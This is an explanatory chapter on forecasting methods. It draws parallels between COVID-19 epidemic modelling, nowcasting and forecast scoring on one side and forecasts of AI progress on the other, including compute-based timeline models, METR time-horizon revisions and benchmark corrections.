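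The R₀ of 2.4 came from early growth in Wuhan, partly from Li and colleagues' data, in which cases doubled only every 7.4 days. With the town's periods of 4 and 2.5 days, Italy's doubling time of 3.1 days implies an R₀ of about 3.0, above the highest value the team tried, 2.6. A higher R₀ makes little difference to total deaths without restrictions, which rise only from 410,000 to 550,000 as R₀ goes from 2.0 to 2.6, but with isolation, quarantine and distancing, deaths more than double over the same range, from 47,000 to 110,000. A higher R₀ would also have made the epidemic arrive sooner, leaving the government less time to act.

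The 510,000 deaths were a projection that assumed no restrictions and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, though newspapers often treated them as a forecast. The report calls those conditions "unlikely", and the British government ordered people to stay at home a week after publication. Britain's lower death toll therefore neither refutes nor confirms the figure. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, later provided files for reproducing the tables, and other researchers reran the code with different inputs, but neither exercise compared the projections with a real epidemic.

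### How people change the epidemic

People who hear of full hospitals and sick neighbours go out less, even when no law requires it. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that such changes were highly likely, but their simulations included only the responses they had specified for each policy, such as half of affected households complying with quarantine.

Suppose people in the town reduce their contacts as deaths rise, so that β is divided by 1 + d/10, where d is the number of deaths per day. Growth stops when 2.4 / (1 + d/10) = 1, which is at 14 deaths a day. Without this reaction, the peak of 38,000 new infections a day would lead to about 340 daily deaths.

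The epidemic also lasts much longer. If deaths fall below 14 a day, people relax and infections grow again, so deaths stay near that level and decline only as immunity builds up. After a year, about 36% of the town has been infected and 3,300 people have died, compared with 8,000 in a few months if nobody reacts. In reality, deaths trail infections by about three weeks, so people react late and relax late, which can turn the plateau into waves. IHME's symmetric curves allowed for neither a plateau nor waves.

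Models that leave out voluntary caution exaggerate the difference between countries with and without strict rules. In April 2020, Gardner, Willem and colleagues adapted Imperial College's Covid-19 model to Sweden, which had kept most shops, restaurants and schools for younger children open, and projected a median of 96,000 deaths under the country's strategy. Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 by the end of July. Other inputs may have been wrong too, but Swedes clearly changed their behaviour without a lockdown. In the United States, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared businesses on either side of borders between areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that.

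Restrictions may still have helped, because orders can start before deaths rise, while voluntary caution mostly starts afterwards. But to estimate how many lives an order will save, a ministry should compare it with what people would do without the order, and 510,000 deaths is the wrong baseline.

### From brains to benchmarks

AI forecasters have tried to build causal models around computing power since the 1980s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when developers could afford it as chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. Its median date was 2050 for *transformative AI*, which it defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

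By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain as a yardstick for computation and added AI's contribution to AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gave 2040 at first, but with newer data its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms had improved faster than he expected. A later model of the same kind, Epoch AI's GATE, gives 2034.

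Forecasters now regard 2050 as too late, though no outcome has yet confirmed this. The AI Futures Project thinks this family of methods has a surprisingly good record, but the record is hard to judge. Hans Moravec, one of its pioneers, predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Shane Legg's of 2028 have not yet arrived. The weakest part of the method is the link between a brain and a training run, which nobody can measure. The AI Futures Project replaced it with a link between computation and benchmark results.

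### Inside the AI Futures model

The model follows the leading AI company through a loop:

1. The company's computing power for training, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, gives its effective compute. If computing power grows 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 13.5-fold.
2. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding. The forecaster decides how much is needed for an Automated Coder, originally by extrapolating METR's time horizons.
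3. AI also gains *research taste*, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results.
4. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, up to the limit of the computing power set aside for them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable.
5. The experiments make the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

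After the Automated Coder, the next milestone is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that can do all AI research without people and has research taste equal to the best human researcher's. The time between the two depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly it improves, and how soon a shortage of computing power holds up experiments. In the model's last stage, AI improves itself until it is much better than the best people at nearly all mental work. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a delay because a company must train a new model before it can benefit from better software, and this made the fastest runs less likely.

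Improvements also get harder to find, which weakens the feedback. The forecasters' earlier model for *AI 2027* left this out, so an AI that permanently doubled research effort would also permanently double the pace of software progress. If each gain needs more effort than the last, a single doubling of effort speeds up progress only for a while. Correcting this, and assuming less help from AI before coding is fully automated, made the projected date about two years later.

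After full automation, progress keeps speeding up only if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the December 2025 version of the model, with typical inputs and without extra computing power or better coding, each doubling of AI's boost to research took 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. Few of the inputs come from data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

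The choice of inputs can matter more than the equations. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Halstead gave the same chance by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. All three use the same model, though each also adjusts the model's output for factors it leaves out.

The equations are also open to dispute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as one skill and leaves out superexponential growth. Its date is close to the AI Futures Project's dates from two months earlier, but that doesn't mean the two models share a mechanism. METR's model isn't meant to show how fast AI would improve after automation, when research taste matters most.

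### Can AI research speed itself up?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines progress in the same loop as a *self-sustaining acceleration* if it would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up does not establish this, because the company's staff and computing power were growing at the time.

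The answer depends on three *elasticities*, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress is self-sustaining if their product is greater than 1:

(gain in algorithmic efficiency from research effort) × (gain in research effort from AI capability) × (gain in AI capability from algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The researchers estimate the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's ECI score. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

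They have almost no data on this second quantity, so they estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Even the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 works out to only about 9% per point, less than the 15% required.

Tripling efficiency once took three times the research effort. The better models that result would multiply research effort by only about 1.9, so progress would continue, but the next gain would come more slowly unless the company added people or chips.

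This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If we use ten instead of three and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% is enough. But if the staff overestimated and the true gain is twofold, the 9% drops to about 4%, which is below the threshold under either estimate of efficiency. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the researchers think the figure is rising.

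Forethought, a research organisation, frames the question in terms of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, if research input grows in step with efficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a median of 1.2 for r and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. At 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long, and at 3.6 it takes 39% less time. The range therefore includes both a rapid slowdown and an explosion, though Forethought thinks acceleration is somewhat more likely than not.

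Even a self-sustaining loop can later hit a bottleneck. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 55% of what it was, and further work on that part can't bring the total below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts instead of steady acceleration. Experiments may also run short of computing power, and some research steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* features a July 2026 report on this last limit, which could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research.

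AI could also get better at AI research without getting much better at other work, where results are harder to check. An analyst forecasting when AI could complete a client's month-long software project should therefore not assume that faster AI research will bring that date forward as much as it would for AI research tasks.

### What forecasters can measure

Epidemiologists can measure most of the parts of a compartment model before an epidemic ends. They ask people to record whom they meet, measure how long one patient takes to infect another, and test blood samples for antibodies to estimate how many people have been infected. In early 2020 many of these measurements were poor, but epidemiologists agreed on what to measure, and the estimates improved within months.

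AI forecasters have no agreed equivalents. For AI's effect on productivity, Cunningham and colleagues cite answers of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers and a figure of 4 times from Anthropic. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI reported that internal coding agents' share of its research computing power had grown 100-fold in six months, but outsiders can't calculate an elasticity from that without the spending shares.

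Some of these gaps could be closed. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and randomised comparisons of people and AI on research tasks. Companies already hold much of this information. Where they consider it too sensitive to publish, they could report it confidentially to governments, which could release industry totals. Sarma and colleagues also want independent researchers to test the influential computing-power models, as climate and economic models are tested now.

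Epidemics have a limit that AI forecasters would lack even with better measurements. Each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, and the number of people is known, so a single wave must eventually peak and decline. Nobody can count the improvements left in AI software, except in special cases. For example, if a program runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Chips, electricity and money may run short, but companies can get more of them, and better AI helps to pay for the expansion.

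Even in epidemics, the depletion of susceptible people guarantees only that infections will eventually peak, not when. A national survey in Spain found antibodies in only about 5% of people in spring 2020, after the first wave had already peaked. Most Spaniards were still susceptible, so the wave had peaked because people had fewer contacts, both because of government orders and by choice.

Human responses could matter just as much for AI, but the published dates mostly leave them out. Lifland and colleagues say their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 for an Automated Coder is therefore closer to Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths if nobody responded than to a forecast of what will happen. An analyst who sees a 40% chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to prevent an Automated Coder by then should lower the probability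 of reaching one by that date from 50% to 30%.

It is harder to predict whether people's reactions will speed up growth or slow it down. In an epidemic, fear usually reduces contacts, which slows growth. In AI, impressive results attract customers and investors, whose money buys more chips and speeds up growth. They can also provoke opposition. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests, and that the American government became more cautious after the release of Claude Mythos Preview. No model described here predicts which response will be stronger, so forecasters have to estimate that separately.

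## Correcting for late, missing and revised data

Trend lines and causal models both start from the latest observations, so an error in those observations carries into the forecast. If today's count is 30% too low, forecasts that apply the right growth rate to it will also be 30% too low next week and next month. In a short record, the latest point also helps set the slope, even though it is usually the least reliable point in the series.

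The ministry's reports arrive late, so it knows much more about last week than about yesterday. The AI analyst's newest point is uncertain because the newest model fails the fewest tasks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, although METR notes that no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. Older points become more certain as the tests improve. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer in January 2026, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

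### The reporting triangle

A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present value of a quantity whose reports are still incomplete. To make one, the ministry needs two dates for each death: when the person died and when the report arrived. Suppose that every report arrives within five days. On Saturday evening the statisticians set out the week's deaths by both dates, with running totals from left to right:

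| Day of death | Reported after 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 21 | 39 | 61 | 72 | 80 | 80 |
| Tuesday | 24 | 52 | 74 | 90 | – | 100 |
| Wednesday | 31 | 59 | 90 | – | – | 120 |
| Thursday | 34 | 70 | – | – | – | 140 |
| Friday | 40 | – | – | – | – | 160 |

This is a *reporting triangle*, named after the shape of the filled-in part. The latest count in each row is all the ministry has so far: 80, 90, 90, 70 and 40. On a plot of those five numbers, deaths would appear to have peaked in midweek and to be falling fast.

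To fill in the gaps, the statisticians work out how much a count usually grows from one column to the next, using only days that have both figures. For Monday to Thursday, 110 deaths had been reported after one day and 220 after two, a factor of 2. The later factors are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.11, and the four multiply to 4. So the ministry usually has 25% of a day's deaths one day later, and the statisticians estimate 40 / 0.25 = 160 deaths for Friday, which has 40 reports so far. On these estimates, deaths rose every day. Insurers use the same method, called the chain ladder, to estimate claims that customers have not yet filed.

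Friday's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 25% of deaths have been reported. If the true share is 20%, there were 200 deaths, and if it is 30%, there were 133. Even if the share were known exactly, chance differences in which reports arrive first would give a 95% interval of roughly 117 to 203. Tuesday's estimate is much more reliable because about 90% of reports are in, so an error of five percentage points would only move it to between 95 and 106.

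An error in Friday's count causes a proportionally larger error in the growth rate. With 100 deaths on Tuesday and 160 on Friday, the doubling time is 4.4 days. It would be 3 days if Friday's count were 200, and 7.2 days if it were 133. The ministry could drop Thursday and Friday from its trend line, but then it would learn about any change two days later.

The estimated share of deaths reported so far can be wrong because a holiday slows registrars down or because they clear a backlog. It can also be wrong if statisticians measure delays only among deaths they already know about. They then leave out the slowest reports, conclude that reporting is faster than it is, and estimate too few deaths. This error is worse in a growing epidemic, because recent deaths make up more of the total and only the quick reports of those have arrived.

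In *Epidemic Tracking and Forecasting*, Rosenfeld and Tibshirani describe revisions to the American COVID-19 data gathered by the Delphi group, which they lead at Carnegie Mellon University. The group's indicators based on medical insurance claims kept changing for up to 60 days because doctors filed late. For many of these indicators, the median gap between the first and final values was over 10%, and values took about 30 days to come within 5% of the final figure. These revisions were regular enough to predict with a statistical model. Health departments' counts also jumped when someone cleared a backlog or finished an audit, and those jumps can't be predicted well from a reporting triangle.

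Some agencies withhold incomplete data. American statistics on deaths from pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19 were not published until at least 20% of a jurisdiction's expected deaths had been reported, which could take several weeks. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani think that forecasters can use even very incomplete figures, as long as someone has saved enough earlier incomplete figures to compare with their final values.

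A reporting triangle can't correct for sources that send nothing. It took until December 2020 for almost all American hospitals to comply with the federal COVID-19 reporting rules. Before then, a national total could rise because more hospitals had started reporting, so an analyst would do better to follow a fixed group that had reported throughout. Dates also have to mean the same thing everywhere. American health departments dated cases differently, using the day of the report, the test, the sample collection or, rarely, the first symptoms.

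### Testing a forecast on the data of its day

A *data vintage* is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later corrections. Most public databases overwrite old values, which destroys earlier vintages. The Delphi group built an open repository called COVIDcast that keeps them. It holds indicators from insurance claims, testing devices, web searches, phone-based mobility data and surveys. The repository records each value with the place and day it describes and the day it was issued, so a revision adds a row without deleting the old one. A researcher can retrieve the data as they stood on, say, 1 December 2020.

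Researchers testing a method on past epidemics need the data as they stood at the time, because today's corrected table contains information that no forecaster had then. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) show how much difference the corrected data can make. They reanalysed a result that Aygün and colleagues published in *Nature* about ERA, a Google system in which language models write and improve scientific software.

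After the 2024/25 season was over, Aygün and colleagues used ERA to forecast that season's COVID-19 hospitalisations in 52 US states and territories, up to three weeks ahead. They compared its forecasts with those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble had made in real time, using the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises intervals that are wide or miss the outcome. ERA appeared to be 11% better, averaging 25.9 against the ensemble's 29.1, but it had corrected data that were not available to the ensemble.

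Bracher and Funk divided the 1,430 combinations of state and week into five groups by how much the last data point available to forecasters later changed.

| Later change in the last data point | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and its comparator performed equally well where revisions hardly changed the data, but ERA appeared 31% better where the data changed by more than a quarter. The forecasts with the nine largest revisions, well under 1% of the total, accounted for a fifth of ERA's advantage. Forecasts for a single date, 28 December, accounted for 28% of the advantage, and reporting is especially unreliable around the holidays.

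Bracher and Funk conclude that virtually all of the 11% came from the revised data. The first and last rows strongly support this. The second row is harder to explain, because ERA scored 8% better there even though the last data point changed by only 1% to 5%. The forecasts were also grouped after the event, and states with small revisions may differ in other ways. Rerunning ERA on the data available when each forecast was made would be a cleaner test.

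The retrospective test could not show whether ERA was better than the ensemble. In the following season, a substantially revised version submitted its forecasts in real time and came first for all three diseases it covered.

An AI analyst can make the same mistake with METR's table. Suppose she tests whether the original trend, one doubling every seven months, would have predicted Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from that of GPT-5, released 109 days earlier. METR's revised figure for GPT-5 is 214 minutes, which gives a prediction of 305 minutes. The revised figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320, so the method seems to work very well. But in August 2025 METR had put GPT-5 at about 138 minutes, so an analyst at the time would have predicted 197. METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289, so that forecast would have been about a third too low.

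### Revisions to the AI record

METR changed its time horizons three times in 2026. It replaced its first task suite, TH1, with TH1.1 in January, issued a correction in March, and released a new suite, TH2, in November. Epoch AI also corrected its collection of hard mathematics problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), and it re-estimates ECI scores from one edition to the next. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The ARC Prize Foundation revised the launch scores in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve.

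| Revision | What changed | By how much | Did the trend survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, TH1 to TH1.1, January 2026 | 73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 edited; new testing software | Two versions of GPT-4 down 35% and 57%; GPT-5 up 55%; Claude Opus 4.5 up 11% | Yes since 2019; faster since 2023 (131 days per doubling, not 165) |
| METR's correction, March 2026 | An unintended penalty removed from the curve fitting | Recent 50% horizons down by up to 20%; earlier models changed less | Yes, slightly slower |
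| METR, TH1.1 to TH2, November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | Doubling time reported at about 110 days | Yes on tasks with checkable answers |
| FrontierMath, June 2026 | Errors addressed in 42% of all problems; hardest tier cut from 50 problems to 43 | Old and new scores not directly comparable | Yes; the best score in that tier went from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026 |
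| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | Audit of 138 problems that models often failed | At least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions | No; OpenAI considers the benchmark no longer useful |
| ARC-AGI-3, April 2026 | Launch scores revised | Best score up from 0.37% to 0.50%, with a different model in the lead | Yes; the best like-for-like score reached 62.7% by September |
| ECI, successive editions | Scores re-estimated | OpenAI's o1 up from 142.3 to 142.7 | Yes; 0.4 points is about ten days of progress |

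METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the full period since 2019 on both TH1 and TH1.1. This agreement is weaker support for the trend than it appears, because METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. Both versions of GPT-4 scored lower on the new tasks. If the three older models would also have scored lower, the full trend line should be steeper.

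METR could at least rule out the new software as the main cause of the changes. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0, and the other three moved less, in both directions. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, and each model's horizon was nearly the same with either one. METR thinks the new tasks follow a slightly different trend from the old ones.

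Readers can easily mistake a change of suite for a change in AI progress. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, presents tenfold yearly growth alongside the release of TH1.1. That rate means one doubling every 110 days, almost the same as the 109 days TH1 had already given for models released since 2024.

The March correction concerned the logistic curve that METR fits to each model's results. METR's fitting program penalised steep curves, so every curve came out a little too flat. A strong model passes most tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the model's horizon. A weak model fails most tasks, so a flatter curve shortens its horizon. The mistake therefore made progress look faster than it was. A 20% cut in a horizon is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks at 131 days per doubling. Horizons doubled nearly eight times between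 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so removing a third of a doubling lengthens the average doubling time by only about 4%.

An analyst could have mistaken the limits of the two benchmarks with faulty scoring for a limit of AI. OpenAI's audit found that at least 82 of the 500 SWE-bench problems have tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could have scored only about 84%, and a logistic curve fitted to the scores would have levelled off there. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. The two errors shift scores in opposite directions, so an analyst needs to know the size of both to calculate their net effect.

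### Corrections that lean one way

Corrections that raise some scores and lower others at random add noise, but their effect on the slope shrinks as the analyst adds models. As with under-ascertainment, an error distorts the growth rate only when its size as a proportion of the true value changes over time.

METR's January revisions depended mostly on how strong the model was. Estimates for the five 2025 models that METR tested on both suites rose by an average of 23%, while those for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by an average of 48% (geometric means). The new suite therefore added about one and a quarter doublings to the growth measured over the same period. All seven models faced the same new tasks, so their changes aren't independent evidence. The March correction, by contrast, lowered recent estimates, and METR's review of its other modelling choices found that most alternatives would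 also lower recent 50% horizons. An analyst using the January figures had some reason to expect a downward revision.

Missing data can also bias an estimate. METR's study of coding uplift randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. It probably underestimated the uplift because some developers who expected AI to help them did not take part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that others took part but withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up. Developers may withhold more of these tasks as AI gets better, so the study could show little progress even while AI is improving rapidly. Recruiting more developers on the same terms would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not remove the bias.

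### Unreleased models as late reports

An analyst could also draw a reporting triangle for AI models, replacing the date of death with the date training finished and the date of the report with the date of the first public measurement. Part of the delay between these dates comes from testing. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker less than four weeks after release, but it did not add GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, until 4 February. A later copy of the tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models still without a time horizon.

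The longer delay can come before release. Anthropic had finished training three models since July without releasing them, and the first had waited more than three months when METR reported on them, according to dates in The Indian Express. If horizons double every 110 days, public figures that are three months behind are too low by a factor of about 1.8. Late reports also affect estimates of the pace. thezvi recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR estimated 1.9 with the newer models included.

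The factor of 1.8 is much rougher than the estimate of 160 deaths for Friday. The ministry can learn its usual delays from thousands of earlier reports, and nearly every death gets reported in the end. Companies release only a few frontier models a year, and some models stay unreleased for years, like Anthropic's from 2022. The delay can also depend on how capable the model is. A company may hold back a weak model because nobody would buy it, or a strong one because it considers the model dangerous. If companies become more cautious, delays will lengthen, and the public record will show a slowdown even if the pace inside the companies stays the same.

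### Keeping a usable record

Forecasters should save the data used for every forecast, along with the date, the test version and the program that produced the estimates. METR makes this easier by publishing its results for both TH1 and TH1.1, along with its analysis code. Without saved copies, old and new figures get mixed up. After the May 2026 update, METR's tracker still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes in its answers to readers, months after METR had raised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes.

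Analysts should never join two series unless several models have been measured both ways. For the 109 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated doubling time for horizons is 90 days with the TH1 figure for GPT-5 and the TH1.1 figure for Claude Opus 4.5, but 188 days with TH1.1 figures for both. A single conversion factor won't work for these series either, because the ratio between them is about 0.5 for GPT-4 and 1.2 for the models of 2025. When the ratio changes like this, analysts should use the new series alone and accept a shorter record.

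The same applies when a company reissues its own data. Naam notes that OpenAI's September figures on research tasks covered January to July, and that in November the company published a longer series with a changed method. An analyst should replace the old series with the new one instead of appending the latest months to the old one. The software around a model also affects its score. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation scored it at 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard setup and at 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. A data series that switched from the first setup to the second would rise by 37 points even though the model was the same.

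When a measure is replaced, the rule agreed in advance can decide how a question resolves. Suppose two people had bet on whether METR would put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at five hours or more. On TH1 the horizon was 289 minutes, so the answer was no. In January the TH1.1 figure of 320 minutes made it yes, and a cut of more than 6% in March would have made it no again. The bettors could have agreed to use the first published figure, which settles the bet quickly but keeps any mistake in that figure. Or they could have agreed to convert the threshold using the models measured on both suites. The horizons of the five models from 2025 rose by a median of 18%, so 300 minutes on TH1 becomes 354 on TH1.1, and the answer in January would still have been no. Under this rule, the bet would be void if fewer than, say, three models were available for the conversion.

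## Scoring forecasts and correcting overconfidence

Two bettors can settle a bet once they agree on which published figure counts, but a forecast with a prediction interval is harder to judge. A wide interval that contains the outcome may be less useful than a narrow one that just misses it, so a score has to count both the width and the size of any miss. It should also give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe.

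### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their real beliefs. It is *strictly proper* if any other report would have a worse expected score (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*).

Many obvious scores reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 70% chance that a company will release a model by June, and her penalty is the gap between her stated probability p and the result, counted as 1 if the release happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so she does best by claiming certainty. If the penalty is the squared gap, as in the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7. It is 0.21 if she reports her true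 belief and 0.30 if she claims certainty.

For prediction intervals, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend the *interval score*:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if it falls outside)

Here l and u are the ends of the interval and 1 − α is its level, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The penalty for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval is 40 for a 95% interval but only 4 for a 50% interval, because the forecaster claimed less confidence in the 50% interval.

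The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines several intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

where y is the outcome and K is the number of intervals. Lower is better. The result is in the same units as the forecast, and with no intervals at all it is simply the distance from the median to the outcome.

Suppose two statisticians at the ministry both expect 700 hospital admissions next week, and 900 patients arrive.

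| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 670–730 | 550–850 |
| 95% interval | 600–800 | 350–1,350 |
| Half the median's error | 100 | 100 |
| 50% interval score | 60 + 4 × 170 = 740 | 300 + 4 × 50 = 500 |
| The same × 0.25 | 185 | 125 |
| 95% interval score | 200 + 40 × 100 = 4,200 | 1,000 |
| The same × 0.025 | 105 | 25 |
| WIS (sum of the three parts / 2.5) | 156 | 100 |

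The wide forecast scores better, although both medians were 200 too low. If only 720 patients had arrived, the narrow forecast would have scored 12 and the wide one 44. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the narrow forecast would have the better expected score only when the chance of 720 admissions was above about 64%.

Two proper scores can still rank the same forecasts differently. In an example by Bracher and colleagues, forecast F expects 60 patients with a standard deviation of 31, forecast G expects 80 with a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. The *logarithmic score*, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, slightly favours F, whose longer tail makes 190 a little more probable. The WIS favours G, by 88.9 to 105.3 in the figures that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) later corrected, because G was closer. G was also more useful for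 ordering beds, since a ministry that planned for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F. The logarithmic score suits decisions in which a single badly misjudged risk would be very harmful.

### Coverage, baselines and the log scale

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fell inside prediction intervals of a given level. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain about 80% of outcomes. But a forecaster could get exactly 95% coverage by giving nineteen extremely wide intervals and one extremely narrow one, so coverage is informative only alongside a score that penalises width.

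A WIS of 100 admissions is also hard to interpret on its own, since some weeks are easier to forecast than others. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams, therefore ran a simple baseline model for comparison. The baseline repeated the latest weekly count for each of the next four weeks and based the width of its intervals on past changes in the counts. Dividing a team's WIS by the baseline's gives a *relative WIS*, and a value below 1 means the team beat the baseline.

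When a quantity grows exponentially, scoring forecasts by absolute error also penalizes overestimates of the growth rate more than equal underestimates. Suppose a country has 1,000 cases a day, growing at a rate of 0.10 a day, so that it has about 4,060 a day two weeks later. A forecaster who puts the growth rate at 0.05 predicts 2,010 and misses by about 2,040, while one who puts it at 0.15 predicts 8,170 and misses by about 4,110. On a log scale, both forecasts are off by about one doubling, so they get the same penalty.

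Bosse and colleagues show that taking logarithms of forecasts and outcomes before scoring keeps the score proper and turns it into a measure of relative error. When they rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub this way, the ranking of the models changed. The new scores penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing the downturn after a peak. They recommend using log-scale scores alongside ordinary ones, which give more weight to weeks when thousands of people are ill, because a health ministry has good reason to care most about those weeks.

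An AI analyst should score time-horizon forecasts in doublings for the same reason. If she forecasts 20 hours and METR reports 40, her forecast was one doubling too low, or 110 days late at the recent pace. ECI scores rise roughly in a straight line, so they don't need this conversion.

### American case forecasts, 2020–2021

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of epidemic forecasts under real conditions. It scored 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases in counties, states and the whole country, made one to four weeks ahead by 26 models from 24 teams.

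Most of the models were overconfident. Across all the forecasts, some models' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and no model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% at any geographic scale. Only seven of the 22 models beat the flat baseline for states, and 11 did for the nation. Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most of the forecasts outperformed the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

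The Hub's ensemble, which took the median of the submitted forecasts, was among the best. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who include the Hub's leaders, reviewed its record for states up to September 2021. One week ahead, its 95% intervals contained between 89% and 92% of outcomes for cases, hospitalisations and deaths. Coverage fell below 80% for cases three and four weeks ahead, but was still 88% for deaths four weeks ahead. This was partly because teams could use recent cases to predict deaths, but had no comparably reliable early signal for cases.

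Those averages include both quiet weeks, when the ensemble did well, and the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when its coverage fell below 50%. In November 2020, coverage was below 50% even for forecasts one week ahead. Teams generally forecast too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Confident forecasts of rising cases were most common at peaks, when growth was about to end. Only three of the 26 models assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

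In the growing and shrinking phases, the flat baseline beat most teams because its intervals were wide, even though it could never predict a change. The teams often had a better idea of the direction of change but were too sure of how large it would be.

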